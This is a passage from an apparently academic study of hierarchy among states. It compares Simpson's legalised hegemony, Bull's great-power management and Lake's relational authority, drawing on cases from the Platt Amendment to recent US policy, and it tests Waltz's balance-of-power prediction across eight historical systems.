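Gerry Simpson, a professor of international law, calls such arrangements "legalised hegemony". Simpson (2004), in *Great powers and outlaw states*, argues that since the early nineteenth century the international legal order has combined the privileges of great powers with sovereign equality. He defines legalised hegemony by three features: lesser states recognise a powerful elite's superior status as a political fact; this status gives the elite constitutional privileges, rights and duties; and its members treat one another roughly as equals.

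On this view, legal equality and great-power privilege developed together, and the privileges were not a departure from an older equality. The Congress of Vienna supports this view, since the powers that monopolised its decisions also ended the ranking of ambassadors by the status of their states. The UN Charter does too, because the great powers needed other states to join, and a promise of equal standing made an unequal vote easier to accept. The 1907 plan for a court is a partial exception, because there the principle of equality prevented a hierarchy from forming.

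States can recognise the privileges of great powers without welcoming them. Simpson (2013), in *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux*, cites the German jurist Heinrich Triepel, who thought hegemony existed where oppression had turned into "joyful subordination". The delegates at San Francisco accepted the veto with little enthusiasm, as a condition of having the organisation.

Hedley Bull, who counted the great powers among the institutions of international society, described many of the same facts differently. In *The Anarchical Society* he wrote that other states recognise the great powers' special rights and duties, and that these powers help keep order by managing their relations with one another and using their local dominance. But he thought they could not spell out their full position in law, because international society rests on equal basic rights and an open ranking would cause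 too much resentment. Bull saw great-power management as a job that some members of a society of equals do, while Simpson sees great-power status as a legal rank within that society.

If a great power's position is a job, as Bull holds, it should pass to another state when its holder can no longer do it, whereas the legal rank Simpson describes can outlast its holder's strength. The Nationalist government of China lost the mainland in 1949 but kept the permanent seat on the Security Council, with its veto, until the General Assembly gave it to the government in Beijing in 1971. For those 22 years it ruled little more than Taiwan. This favours Simpson, since on Bull's reading the seat should have changed hands much sooner. Britain and France have also kept their seats although India and Japan now have larger economies than either.

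Another test of the Security Council's authority is whether states obey it when they have nothing to fear from its members. In 2001 it ordered all states to make the financing of terrorism a crime, and many rewrote their laws. They had agreed under Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. But the United States was also pressing for these laws after the attacks of 11 September, so this case does not show whether states complied because they accepted the Council's authority or because they feared the United States.

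Simpson's reading fits the United Nations better, because its members gave the Council a right to command them. Bull's fits the Concert better, because the Greeks and the Dutch gave its powers no such right. Those powers relied on their strength and on a loose claim to speak for Europe. Even in the United Nations, the hierarchy is limited. The Council can order a member to act on matters of peace and security, but France cannot do so alone, and it can veto any Council order directed at itself.

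### Who decided what

In the nineteenth century any sovereign state could lawfully go to war, except those the great powers had made neutral. The UN Charter forbids all members to use force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, but a permanent member can veto Council action against itself or its allies.

States of every size make their own treaties, though Belgium's neutrality barred it from alliances until the First World War. Today, obligations under the UN Charter override those under any other treaty, so the Security Council can require a state to suspend a trade agreement to apply sanctions.

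The Concert chose a king for Greece and limited Belgium's choice of one. The UN Charter gives no state the right to choose another's government, although the Security Council's permanent members have often replaced governments by force or in secret. Each permanent member can also block a state from joining the UN, because the General Assembly can admit a new member only on the Council's recommendation, which is subject to the veto.

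Each sovereign state kept control of its own courts and taxes, except in the mandates, where the mandatory power ran or supervised both. The United Nations cannot tax anyone directly, but the General Assembly, where the five permanent members of the Security Council have no veto, decides what each member state must pay towards the UN budget.

The great powers' main duty is to keep the peace. UN members gave the Security Council "primary responsibility" for this, but no one can compel it to act. In April 1994, two weeks into the genocide in Rwanda, it voted to reduce the peacekeeping force there from about 2,500 people to 270.

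A state with a complaint against a great power can take it to the General Assembly, whose resolutions on such matters are not binding, or to the International Court of Justice if the great power has accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 1986 the court found that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua by mining its harbours and supporting armed rebels. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

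### What equality has been worth since decolonisation

Formal equality seems to have mattered most for survival. Viola cites David Strang, who studied political units outside Europe between 1415 and 1987 and found that recognised states tended to keep their status, while unrecognised ones were far more likely to lose their independence or pass from one Western power to another. Recognition may explain only part of this difference, since Europeans were readier to recognise states that they could not easily conquer. The period after 1945 is better evidence, because dozens of states gained recognition without the strength to defend themselves, and almost none has since disappeared through conquest. Nuclear weapons, nationalism and the falling profits of empire probably also helped them survive.

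When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council declared the annexation void and authorised the war that reversed it. In 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its own annexation of four Ukrainian regions. The General Assembly then rejected the annexation by 143 votes to 5, but Russia kept the land it held.

Equality has done less to give weak states influence over the rules. Former colonies have had a majority in the General Assembly since the 1960s and used it to condemn colonial rule and put economic development on the agenda. They have had much less success in bodies that control money. Votes in the International Monetary Fund depend largely on the size of a country's economy. Viola and colleagues note that as the American share of votes fell, members raised the majority needed for major decisions, which let the United States keep its veto. They also describe how rich countries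 presented the agreements that founded the World Trade Organization in 1995 as a single package, which poorer countries had to accept or reject as a whole. Many of those countries signed even though the package did not give them what they wanted on farm trade and required them to adopt new patent and copyright laws.

Legal standing has sometimes helped a very small state against a much stronger one. Nauru, a Pacific island that was once a Class C mandate, became independent in 1968. In 1989 it sued Australia, its former administrator, over land ruined by phosphate mining. The International Court of Justice rejected Australia's main objections to hearing the case, and in 1993 Australia settled for 107 million Australian dollars.

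Taiwan has far more people and money than Nauru but not the same standing, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. According to Viola, the World Health Organization for this reason at first denied Taiwan aid during the 2003 SARS epidemic.

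## The United States and its subordinate states

Nauru and the other small countries that joined the United Nations after decolonisation have no legal superior, but David Lake has argued since the 1990s that many states still have one in practice, usually the United States. The United States has seldom openly claimed authority over another country, so most of his evidence is indirect. However, it wrote such authority into treaties with Cuba and three Pacific island states, all of which it recognised as independent.

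### Cuba under the Platt Amendment

When the United States went to war with Spain over Cuba in 1898, Congress promised to leave the island's government to its people. American troops then occupied Cuba for several years. In 1901, while Cuban delegates were writing a constitution, Congress made the army's departure depend on a list of conditions called the Platt Amendment. The Cubans had to add the list to their constitution and repeat it in a permanent treaty. The National Archives' *Platt Amendment (1903)* reproduces the treaty.

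Under the Platt Amendment, Cuba could not make a treaty that impaired its independence or gave a foreign power control of its territory, and it could not take on debts that its ordinary revenues would not cover. It had to carry out sanitation plans, partly to keep epidemics out of southern American ports, and to sell or lease land for naval stations. Article III gave the United States a right to intervene to preserve Cuban independence and to maintain a government "adequate for the protection of life, property, and individual liberty". Since Washington decided what was adequate, this was close to the power British officials claimed over misgoverned Indian states. The delegates to Cuba's constitutional convention accepted the terms by 16 votes to 11. General Leonard Wood, who governed the island, told Theodore Roosevelt privately that they left Cuba little or no independence.

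Unlike Tunisia or Morocco, Cuba kept its own diplomats. It had a vote at the Hague conference of 1907, although an American was then governing the country. The previous year, opponents of President Tomás Estrada Palma had rebelled over a fraudulent election. He asked for American troops, and when Washington tried to mediate instead, he and his ministers resigned so that Cuba had no government. The Americans then ran the country until 1909. The National Archives list further interventions in 1912, 1917 and 1920, and the revolt of 1917 was also about an election. Article III gave losing politicians a reason to rebel, because disorder might bring in the Americans, who might order a new vote.

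A revolution in Cuba in 1933 brought Ramón Grau San Martín to power, and his government denounced the Platt Amendment. The United States refused to recognise his government and kept warships offshore, but it did not invoke Article III, and he fell after about four months. In May 1934 the United States signed a treaty with his successor that ended the amendment but kept the naval base at Guantánamo Bay. By then it had little to lose by giving up its legal right to intervene, since Grau's fall had shown that it had other means of influence.

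### Free association in the Pacific

The Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau were part of a Japanese mandate under the League of Nations, and from 1947 the United States administered them for the United Nations. They became self-governing under agreements called Compacts of Free Association, which took effect in 1986 for the first two and in 1994 for Palau. Each government conducts its foreign relations in its own name, but the United States has "full authority and responsibility" for defence. It must defend the islands as it would its own territory, and it may keep other countries' forces out. The island governments must refrain from any action that the United States, after consulting them, decides is incompatible with this responsibility. Islanders can live and work in the United States without a visa. In 2024 Congress approved about $7 billion in support over twenty years.

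The compacts resemble treaties of protection, but the islands' voters had to approve them. Palau's constitution required a three-quarters majority for any agreement that allowed nuclear weapons into the country. Its compact repeatedly won a majority but fell short of three-quarters, and it took effect only after Palauans lowered the threshold. Each state can also end its compact, although the American right to exclude foreign forces would continue under separate agreements.

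The Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau are all members of the United Nations. Micronesia recognises Beijing, while the other two recognise Taiwan. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, sued it and eight other nuclear powers for failing to disarm. But all three states voted in 2022 to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In February 2025 the United States changed sides and voted against a General Assembly resolution on the war, and the Marshall Islands and Palau were among the 17 states that joined it. These two had little reason of their own to change their position. Formal American control of defence seems to influence how these states vote on other matters, though aid probably explains some of this.

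### Lake's bargain

Lake wants to explain relationships that have no such text. He starts from two ideas of authority. In the formal-legal idea, a law confers authority on whoever holds an office, as California's constitution did when the actor Arnold Schwarzenegger became governor. No law above states confers such an office on any of them, so on this view no state can have authority over another. In the relational idea, authority comes from an exchange in which the ruler provides order and the ruled accept that they ought to obey the commands needed to maintain it.

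Lake (2009) argues in *Regional hierarchy* that one state can have authority over the people of another. He takes his definition of order from Hedley Bull, for whom it consists of security against violence, property that is not constantly challenged, and promises that people keep. A dominant state that supplies these acquires a right to issue certain commands and punish disobedience, and the subordinate has a duty to comply. The relationship is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by abandoning it while the other keeps to it. If the dominant state stops protecting its subordinates, they withdraw their consent. Lake accepts that the international system as a whole is anarchic, but he calls it a fallacy of division to infer that every relationship within it must be anarchic too.

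Lake treats authority as a matter of degree, and measures hierarchy by how many of the subordinate's actions the dominant state can legitimately regulate. A government might accept that Washington can forbid it to ally with a rival power, but not that Washington can order it into a war. Lake's approach is close to Maine's view of sovereignty as a bundle of separate powers, but Lake looks for those powers in what the parties accept, rather than in treaties and usage as Maine did.

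He also explains why subordinates cluster in regions. Protecting one state tends to protect its neighbours, which gives the dominant state a reason to demand something from them in return. Once it has built bases and a fleet to defend one country, defending a second costs much less, so it can ask each to give up less of its freedom. Subordinates also make the dominant state's punishments look legitimate to one another. When American troops intervened in the Dominican Republic in 1965, the Organization of American States turned the operation into an inter-American force under a Brazilian commander, although the number of Latin American soldiers never exceeded 14 per cent of the number of Americans.

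### Four measures of subordination

Lake scored countries for the years 1950 to 2000 on two measures of security hierarchy and two of economic hierarchy. He scaled each so that the highest score in 1995 equals one, then added the measures in each pair and scaled the sum in the same way.

| Measure | How Lake calculates it | Highest in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| American troops | Troops stationed in the country, divided by its population | Panama |
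| Independent alliances | 1 divided by the number of allies that the United States does not share, counting the country itself as one | Nearly all of the Americas and western Europe |
| Exchange rate | Four steps from a floating currency to adopting the dollar | Eleven countries, mostly in the Caribbean and Central America |
| Trade dependence | Trade with the United States as a share of GDP, minus the shares for the other four permanent members of the Security Council | Canada |

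On the alliance measure, a country scores 1 if all its allies are also allied with the United States, a quarter if three of them are not, and zero if it has no alliance with the United States itself. By the combined scores, the state most subordinate to the United States in 1995 was Panama in security and Canada in economics.

Each measure records dependence, and Lake has to argue that dependence reveals consent. If a government hosts foreign troops and builds its defence plans around them, he infers that it regards their influence as legitimate. If it fails for decades to find other trading partners, he infers that it has tacitly accepted the influence that trade gives its main partner, much as British officials in India treated the princes' acquiescence as consent. But Canada sells mostly to the United States because they share a very long border, and it would do so whether or not Canadians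 thought Washington had any right to command them.

Panama is an even less convincing case of consent. American troops were there because of a 1903 treaty that no Panamanian had signed, which gave the United States rights in the canal zone "as if it were the sovereign". Riots over the zone in 1964 led to treaties in 1977 that required the troops to leave by the end of 1999. So in 1995 Panama was at the top of Lake's list of subordinate states because of troops that were already due to leave.

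The alliance measure can both understate and overstate subordination. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Israel score zero because they have no formal alliance with Washington, as Lake acknowledges. Yet he wrote elsewhere that the United States established a protectorate over the Gulf states in the 1991 war, and that under it they gave up their independent foreign policies and followed its lead. Nicaragua presumably scored high in the 1980s because it still belonged to the Rio Pact, the hemisphere's mutual defence treaty, even though the United States was arming rebels against its government.

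### What the tests found

Lake predicts that subordinate states will spend less on defence, trade more openly, receive help from the dominant state in crises, and follow it into war. His first large test, *Escape from the State of Nature* (Lake 2007), found that states in hierarchical relationships spend significantly less of their GDP on defence, and concluded that "subordination pays".

*Rules and Enforcement*, a chapter of course notes on the causes of war, reanalyses Lake's data with a statistical model better suited to spending figures, controlling for income, democracy, military strength, other alliances and current disputes. The coefficient on security hierarchy is −1.46, which means that a country with Panama's score in 1995 would spend a share of GDP on defence about 77 per cent smaller than an otherwise similar country with a score of zero. The margin of error is wide, from about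 38 to 91 per cent. Few countries came near Panama's score, and at a fifth of it the predicted reduction is about a quarter. Economic hierarchy had no significant effect, as Lake had also found.

The same notes extend the argument to whether countries start disputes that involve threats or the use of force. The predicted chance that a country starts one in a given year is about 8 per cent with no security hierarchy and under 1 per cent at hierarchy scores between two and three. Only a few countries in earlier decades can have scored that high, since the maximum for 1995 is one. At a score of one, the same coefficient implies a chance of roughly 3 per cent.

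Lake's evidence is much weaker within regions. When he adds a control for each region, the effects of hierarchy usually become statistically insignificant, as he reports in a footnote. He attributes this to the difficulty of separating the effect of a state's own subordination from that of its neighbours'. He may be right, but his evidence still comes mainly from comparing Latin America and western Europe with the rest of the world. Latin American states have other reasons to keep small armies, since most of their threats have been internal and two oceans separate them from great powers other than the United States.

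Lake also compares eight regions. North America and western Europe had the most American hierarchy and the most peaceful relations, while South Asia, the Middle East and southern Africa had little of either. Western Europe is his best regional case because its states had fought two world wars before the Americans came, although nuclear weapons, democracy and economic integration arrived in the same decades. South-East Asia fits less well, because its regional organisation, ASEAN, developed into a working security body after American forces had left Vietnam.

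### Obedience or free-riding

An ally that spends little on defence may be keeping its side of a bargain, or it may be free-riding, the economists' term for letting someone else pay for it. Both explanations predict low spending, but they differ over what the ally gives in return.

American presidents often complained that their allies contributed too little. The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma* reports that John F. Kennedy threatened to withdraw troops from West Germany unless it helped to pay for them, and that Jimmy Carter used similar leverage to get South Korea to raise defence spending to 6 per cent of its national product. If Washington had a recognised right to command its allies' defence policies, it should not have needed such threats. Lake can answer that low spending is the reward for subordination and that American authority covered other matters. But then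 low spending is evidence of American protection, and reveals little about whether the United States had authority over these countries.

Other research complicates the spending result. Allen, Flynn and Vandusky-Allen (2015) found that larger American deployments in a region go together with higher defence spending by NATO allies, which may mean that allied and American forces complement each other. *Free Riding, Network Effects, and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks* finds that a single defence cooperation agreement between two countries tends to raise their spending, while membership of a dense web of agreements lowers it. One explanation is that closely linked armies become more efficient, in which case the lower spending reflects neither obedience nor cheating. It is also hard to say how much spending would be fair. Lanoszka points out in *Do Allies Really Free Ride* that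 Eisenhower was unsure what he wanted from his allies, and that NATO set a precise target, 2 per cent of GDP, only in 2006.

Joining wars is better evidence, because a free rider would stay out. Lake (2009), in *Hierarchy in International Relations*, tested his theory on crises, wartime coalitions and yearly spending, and found that subordinates are more likely to join wars once the United States is fighting. Nearly all Latin American states followed the United States into the two world wars, although few had much at stake. Lake regards most such support as symbolic, since the joiners often sent no troops.

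The Iraq war of 2003 shows how symbolic subordinate states' support for the United States could be. The White House's list of nearly fifty supporting countries included the Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Palau and Costa Rica, none of which has an army. Costa Rica came off the list after its constitutional court ordered the government to withdraw its support. Canada, at the top of Lake's economic ranking, and Germany, with tens of thousands of American troops on its soil, refused to take part. Lake's theory allows for such refusals, since authority can cover some matters and not others, but this makes any single refusal hard to count as evidence against the theory.

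### Domination, intermediaries and indirect rule

Lanoszka doubts that consent is the right place to look. His 2013 article *Beyond consent and coercion* draws on republican political theory, in which a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could interfere at any moment. A state is subordinate in this sense if another can interfere in its affairs arbitrarily, even if it seldom does. This describes Cuba after 1934 better than the idea of a contract does. Washington had given up its right to intervene, but Cuban politicians had seen what happened to Grau. However, almost any small neighbour of a great power lives under some such threat. Unless the definition is limited to states whose superior faces no effective rules, it comes close to counting unequal power as hierarchy.

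Paul MacDonald agrees with Lake that hierarchy requires authority but disagrees about its source. In *Embedded authority* (2017) he argues that authority between states depends less on written rules than on informal practice and on ties with intermediaries, such as officials, bankers and soldiers in the weaker country. A dominant state gains influence through access to people who can get things done, and through brokerage, the advantage it gets from connecting groups that have no other link. MacDonald also notes that Lake once conceded that negotiating a hierarchy voluntarily might demand almost too much of the dominant state, and that Lake stressed coercion by technologically superior powers in those cases.

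Lake's later work gives local allies a larger role. In *Legitimating Power* (2013), he argued that hierarchy creates winners and losers inside the subordinate country and so affects who governs it and whether it is democratic. Hierarchy can coexist with elections if it brings large gains or if most citizens want roughly what Washington wants. When the gains are small and most citizens want something very different, the United States ends up supporting autocrats. *Indirect Rule* (2024) develops this into a general account in which the dominant state supports a faction in the subordinate country, and the faction adopts policies that the dominant state prefers and that the faction might not otherwise adopt. Lake expects this arrangement where the dominant state has much to lose, as with a canal, and governing through allies takes few resources. His cases are Central America and the Caribbean,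 western Europe after 1945, and the Arab Middle East.

Including indirect rule also makes the theory's account of consent more realistic. The people who accept the bargain may be a minority, and the majority may resent both them and the Americans. The Ottoman sultan's Phanariot princes were in a similar position.

### Open claims in 2025 and 2026

In his second term Donald Trump began to state American claims openly. In his January 2025 inaugural address he said of the Panama Canal, "we're taking it back." The following month Panama announced that it would leave China's Belt and Road investment programme, and in April it agreed to let American troops rotate through former American bases. In October the United States offered Argentina a $20 billion currency swap, and Trump said that he would not be generous if President Javier Milei's side lost the coming legislative elections. This is indirect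 rule as Lake describes it, except that dominant states do not usually announce the terms in public. In its national security strategy, published in December, Trump's administration declared a "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine, the 1823 warning against European interference in the Americas.

On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked Caracas, seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York for trial. Trump said that the United States would "run" Venezuela until a transition. Unlike in Cuba in 1906, it did not appoint a governor. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, and Trump warned that she would face severe consequences if she did not do what he wanted. Washington also took control of Venezuelan oil sales. The Security Council met but could not act against the United States, which has a veto.

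Two weeks later Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his demand for Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. He withdrew the threat within days and said he would not use force. A 1951 agreement already gave the United States wide military rights there, and Denmark had sent troops to Afghanistan and Iraq alongside American forces. In Lake's terms, Denmark had kept its side of the bargain, so a superior that wanted to preserve its authority had no reason to threaten Denmark.

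In a 2025 article in the journal *International Organization*, Stacie Goddard and Abraham Newman call the emerging order "neo-royalist". Its main actors are small cliques of rulers, relatives and business allies, who use the state's power to collect money and marks of respect, much as early modern courts did. On this view, Lake's question about what the American state gives and gets is the wrong one, because the gains go to the clique. Neo-royalism explains the personal flattery and private deals around the administration better than it explains the administration's interest in Greenland, where American planners have had strategic interests since the Second World War.

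If Lake is right, threats against loyal subordinates should lead them to look for other protectors. Canada signed a security and defence partnership with the European Union in June 2025, and European governments have sharply increased their defence budgets. Russia's war in Ukraine and American demands for higher spending also explain the increases, but Canada began looking for partners across the Atlantic soon after Trump started calling it the fifty-first state.

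### What Washington can decide

Washington controls decisions about defence in the three Pacific states. Other subordinate states may legally choose whether to go to war, but American bases on their territory can involve them in a conflict regardless of their wishes. An American general has long had the right to command South Korea's forces in wartime, though the two governments have agreed to end this arrangement.

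Subordinate states make their own treaties, restricted mainly by specific clauses. For example, the 2020 trade agreement with Canada and Mexico lets two members leave and make their own pact if the third signs a free-trade deal with a "non-market" country, which in practice means China.

The United States has no recognised right to choose another country's ruler. It has nevertheless removed several rulers, including Panama's Manuel Noriega in 1989, but has more often helped a preferred candidate with money or recognition.

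Subordinate governments run their own courts and collect their own taxes. Under agreements with host governments, American military courts try most offences that American soldiers commit on duty. This is a limited version of the old consular privileges. From 2004, committees with American majorities approved how Micronesia and the Marshall Islands spent their grants. Ecuador and El Salvador have no monetary policy of their own because they use the dollar.

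The United States has a duty to defend its allies, but the duty is seldom absolute. The North Atlantic Treaty obliges each member to take "such action as it deems necessary" if another is attacked. Lake thinks this vagueness is deliberate, because a completely certain guarantee would encourage allies to provoke their neighbours.

No court can compel Washington to act on a subordinate's complaint. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, during the Nicaragua case, and American judges dismissed the Marshall Islands' suit over disarmament. But most subordinates can end the arrangement, unlike the Indian princes. The Philippine senate rejected a new bases treaty in 1991, and the Americans left the following year. Ecuador refused to renew an air base lease that expired in 2009. Cuba has demanded Guantánamo back since its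 revolution in 1959 and refuses to cash the rent cheques, but under the 1934 treaty the lease ends only if both governments agree or the Americans leave.

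## What the cases share, where they differ, and whether they refute anarchy

In each of the seven ranked orders, subordinates lost some powers and kept others, and no two orders divided powers the same way.

| Order | War | Treaties | Choice of ruler | Courts and taxes | The superior's duty | Recourse against the superior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holy Roman Empire | Larger estates could fight abroad, but not each other | Estates, if not directed against the emperor or Empire | Inheritance or local election; the emperor removed a few rulers | Territorial rulers, with appeal to imperial courts from most lands | Uphold the estates' rights and the peace | Courts, the Diet, foreign guarantors, the next imperial election |
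| China's tributaries | Mostly the tributary | The tributary | Local politics; the emperor confirmed the winner | The tributary | Protection, which the Ming gave Korea but not Ryukyu | Petition, evasion or war |
| Ottoman vassals | The sultan, though Bulgaria fought Serbia by itself | Mostly the sultan; Bulgaria and Egypt made some agreements | The sultan invested rulers, and other powers increasingly had a say | The vassal; consuls judged most Europeans | Protection, which the sultan was less and less able to give | Rival great powers |
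| Indian princes | Britain | Britain | Heirs whom Britain recognised; Britain could depose them | The prince, with exceptions for Europeans, railways and garrisons | Defence and preservation of the dynasty | Petition to the Viceroy and London |
| Protectorates | The protector | The protector, or the ruler with its consent | The dynasty, if the protector approved of the heir | Local courts for local people; the protector often ran the taxes | Defence against outsiders | Petition, or appeal to the protector's public |
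| Great powers and smaller states | Any state before 1945; now only in self-defence or with Security Council authority | Each state, subject to the UN Charter | Each state, though the Concert chose a king for Greece | Each state | Keep the peace | General Assembly, or the International Court of Justice if the great power consents |
| United States and its subordinates | Each state, but Washington controls defence in three Pacific states | Each state, with limits for Cuba until 1934 | Each state, though Washington has removed or backed some rulers | Each state | Defence, usually in qualified terms | Ending the arrangement, where its terms allow |

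### Which powers subordinates lost first

Indian princes and most protected rulers gave up their foreign relations before their powers at home. The Nizam of Hyderabad did so in 1798, and six years later the East India Company secured its own candidate as his chief minister. The bey of Tunis gave France a free hand in his internal government two years after he gave up his diplomacy. Diplomacy was easier to take over than internal government, but the foreign interests that came with it usually drew the superior into internal government as well. This did not happen in Bhutan, where foreigners had few interests.

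The Holy Roman Empire divided powers the other way round. Its estates could make alliances abroad, while subjects in most territories could sue their ruler in an imperial court. The Empire does not fit easily on Watson's spectrum, because the emperor had some authority inside the estates without controlling their diplomacy.

Chinese tributaries mostly kept both their diplomacy and their courts. They gave up the claim to be the emperor's equals, though some did so only in letters to Beijing. The Ottoman vassals gained powers over time. Bulgaria had its own army and commercial agreements while it was still legally tributary, which gave it far more autonomy than the Phanariot princes of Wallachia had.

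### When rank and power did not match

The higher-ranked party was usually also the more powerful one, and when it was, nobody can tell whether a subordinate was obeying rank or power. Cases where the two diverged are more useful. The sultan remained suzerain of Bulgaria for 30 years although he could hardly have removed its prince, and Egypt remained legally Ottoman for 32 years after British troops landed. The Nationalist government of China kept its UN Security Council veto for 22 years after losing the mainland. Frederick II of Prussia remained a member of an empire whose army he had routed.

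In each of these cases, some strong state wanted the old rank to continue. Britain's legal case for staying in Egypt depended on the sultan's title. The powers at Berlin had chosen a tributary Bulgaria as a compromise among themselves. Frederick wanted the Empire's rules to restrain the Habsburgs, and the United States defended the Nationalists' seat. A title that outlives its holder's strength therefore does not prove that subordinates accepted his right to command, since it may have survived only because it was useful to someone else.

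Korea's loyalty to the failing Ming in 1636 is better evidence, because the Ming were the only outside power that gained from it. Once the Manchus had won, though, Korea deferred to the stronger power, whatever educated Koreans thought in private.

### What made protection last

Courts protected weak members of an order when somebody was willing to enforce the judgments. Hanover occupied Mecklenburg-Schwerin to enforce a judgment against its duke, and the duchy survived, but nobody could enforce a judgment against Prussia. Nauru could sue Australia only because Australia had accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

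A second patron helped if the two patrons were rivals, as Russia and the sultan were in the Romanian principalities. It did little for Ryukyu, where Satsuma and China both profited from the arrangement.

Some superiors protected their subordinates because they benefited from restraint. The Habsburg emperors needed the votes of small estates in the Diet, and Britain stopped annexing Indian states after annexation had helped cause a very expensive war. This kind of protection ended when the advantage did. The Habsburgs took two bishoprics for themselves in 1803, and Britain had little use for the princes once it decided to leave India.

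It also mattered whether subordinates could act together. After Mecklenburg, the imperial electors could bind the next emperor, whereas Indian princes and Chinese tributaries mostly faced their superiors alone. But an assembly did not guarantee protection, since the Diet itself gave legal form to the abolition of most of the Empire's smaller members.

All these protections were much stronger when the leading powers disagreed, as Austria and Prussia did over Germany until the 1790s and Britain and France did over Egypt until their bargain of 1904.

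### How the orders ended

Most subordinates either became independent or were absorbed, as Bluntschli had expected of vassals, though often by a power other than their old suzerain. India absorbed the princely states after Britain left, Japan annexed Ryukyu and later Korea, and France took over Vietnam. Most of the exceptions are small. Liechtenstein outlived the Holy Roman Empire and Napoleon's confederation, and the three Pacific states still have their compacts with Washington.

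Subordinates seldom ended a hierarchical order by rebelling. Lê Lợi's rebellion in Vietnam succeeded, but he then returned to tributary rank. More often, the superior lost a war or withdrew, and the subordinates' fate depended on who was nearby. Romania and Bulgaria survived as states among several great powers, none of which would let another take the whole region. Hyderabad was surrounded by India, which annexed it.

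The United States agreed to end the Platt Amendment because it could still influence who governed Cuba. The permanent members of the Security Council have less reason to give up the veto, because nothing else would give them equivalent power inside the Council.

### The anarchist reply

A defender of Waltz can accept all this history, because the theory of anarchy is about the polities at the top. Britain, France, Russia and Austria had no common ruler, and neither did the Qing and the Zunghars. On this view, the quarrel between the Gaekwar of Baroda and the Viceroy was a matter of British imperial politics and differed only in detail from a quarrel between London and an English county.

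The cases support this reply in one important way. If the survival of vassals and small estates depended on divisions among the leading powers, then anarchy among those powers explains much of what happened below them. Romania's legal relationship with the sultan, for example, does not by itself explain how it became a state.

But the reply requires a line between domestic and international politics, and several subordinate states took part in both. Bulgaria was still an Ottoman vassal when it defeated Serbia in 1885 and when it sent delegates to the Hague Peace Conference in 1907. If everything beneath a suzerain is domestic, Bulgaria's war with Serbia was partly an Ottoman domestic affair, which nobody at the time believed. Prussia is a harder case for the reply, because its king ruled a great power while also being a member of the Holy Roman Empire.

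Defenders of the thesis could also protect it from any counterevidence by declaring each newly discovered hierarchy to be the inside of a state. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, object to a similar move in the case of Rome. Rome had independent neighbours, including the Parthian Empire in the east and German tribes in the north. They write that "nothing is excluded by the term" if such neighbours are enough to make the whole system anarchic. They prefer to call a system mainly hierarchic if one member dominates most of it politically and militarily.

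Silviya Lechner defended anarchy on different grounds in 2017. Donnelly had argued that the discipline managed well enough before it made the concept central. Lechner replied that critics should not judge a concept apart from the theory that uses it. In Waltz's theory, anarchy belongs with claims about like units and the distribution of power, and the theory has its own account of how anarchy relates to hierarchy. The existence of an Indian prince does not refute such a theory, because a theorist can leave him out, as an economist might leave out households that grow their own food.

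This is a reasonable defence of abstraction, but it means the theory should be tested by its predictions. The prediction that units will be alike fits poorly if the subordinates are included. Hyderabad ran courts and collected taxes but did not wage war or conduct diplomacy, while Vietnam did all four. If the subordinates are left out, the prediction fits much better, but partly because the theorist has removed most of the unlike units.

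### Eight systems and the balance of power

Waltz's best-known prediction is that states under anarchy will balance against any state that threatens to dominate them. He wrote that hegemony leads to balance and has done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". He therefore concluded that American predominance after the Cold War was unnatural and would not last.

The prediction is that when one state grows strong enough to dominate the system, others will ally against it, build up their own forces, or copy the army and administration that made it strong. Neighbours should react more than distant states, because they are more likely victims and can fight defensively. Strong states should react more than very weak ones, which may hide or bandwagon, meaning join the stronger side. The result should be a system with two or more leading powers.

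Kaufman and colleagues wanted to test this outside modern Europe, because theorists had built the theory from European history. Their eight case studies cover Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BCE, the Greek cities facing Persia, Rome's rise among the Greek states, the Roman constitution and empire, ancient India, ancient China's warring states, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. Victoria Hui wrote the chapter on ancient China, and David Kang wrote the one on East Asia.

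They counted a state as balancing only if it acted against a potential master of the whole system. A state that allied with that power against a local enemy counted as bandwagoning, even if its rulers thought they were balancing against that enemy. But they also gave the theory two chances to succeed, by checking whether each system stayed balanced and, if it did not, whether states had at least tried to balance and been overwhelmed.

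The outcome was hegemony "over and over again". Wohlforth, Little and colleagues present the joint findings in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007). They conclude that more than 2,000 years of evidence do not fit any theory that expects a general tendency towards balance.

Kaufman and colleagues draw on several theories to explain why balancing might fail. Every threatened state benefits if someone stops the rising power, so each is tempted to leave the task to others. States may also disagree about which power is the greatest danger, and an alliance that brings down the old hegemon can clear the way for a new one. An ambitious ruler can make balancing harder by bribing officials in a target state or offering one victim a share of another's land. Even a government that sees the danger may fail to copy its rival's reforms, because the burden would fall on powerful people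 at home.

An empire that could govern the territory it conquered could use taxes and soldiers from there for its next conquest. Kaufman and colleagues therefore treat administrative skill as a cause of hegemony, much as Butcher and Griffiths link centralisation to the ability to move officials and money. Geography had no consistent effect in the eight cases. The Aegean hindered the Persians, whereas the Romans made the Mediterranean one of their main communications routes. Expansion could also produce new opponents, because tribes on an empire's border had a reason to organise as states.

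A sceptic could question the choice of systems and dates. Assyria, Rome, the Mauryan empire in India and the Qin in China are famous partly because they conquered their neighbours. The Indian study ends in 232 BCE, when the emperor Ashoka died with most of the subcontinent under Mauryan rule. The dynasty fell about fifty years later, and a study that continued for another three centuries would have counted many more years without a hegemon. These choices make it hard to say how common hegemony has been. They are a much weaker defence of Waltz's prediction, because he said that balances recur everywhere, and a few long-lasting exceptions are enough to refute that.

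### Why hegemony is not yet governance hierarchy

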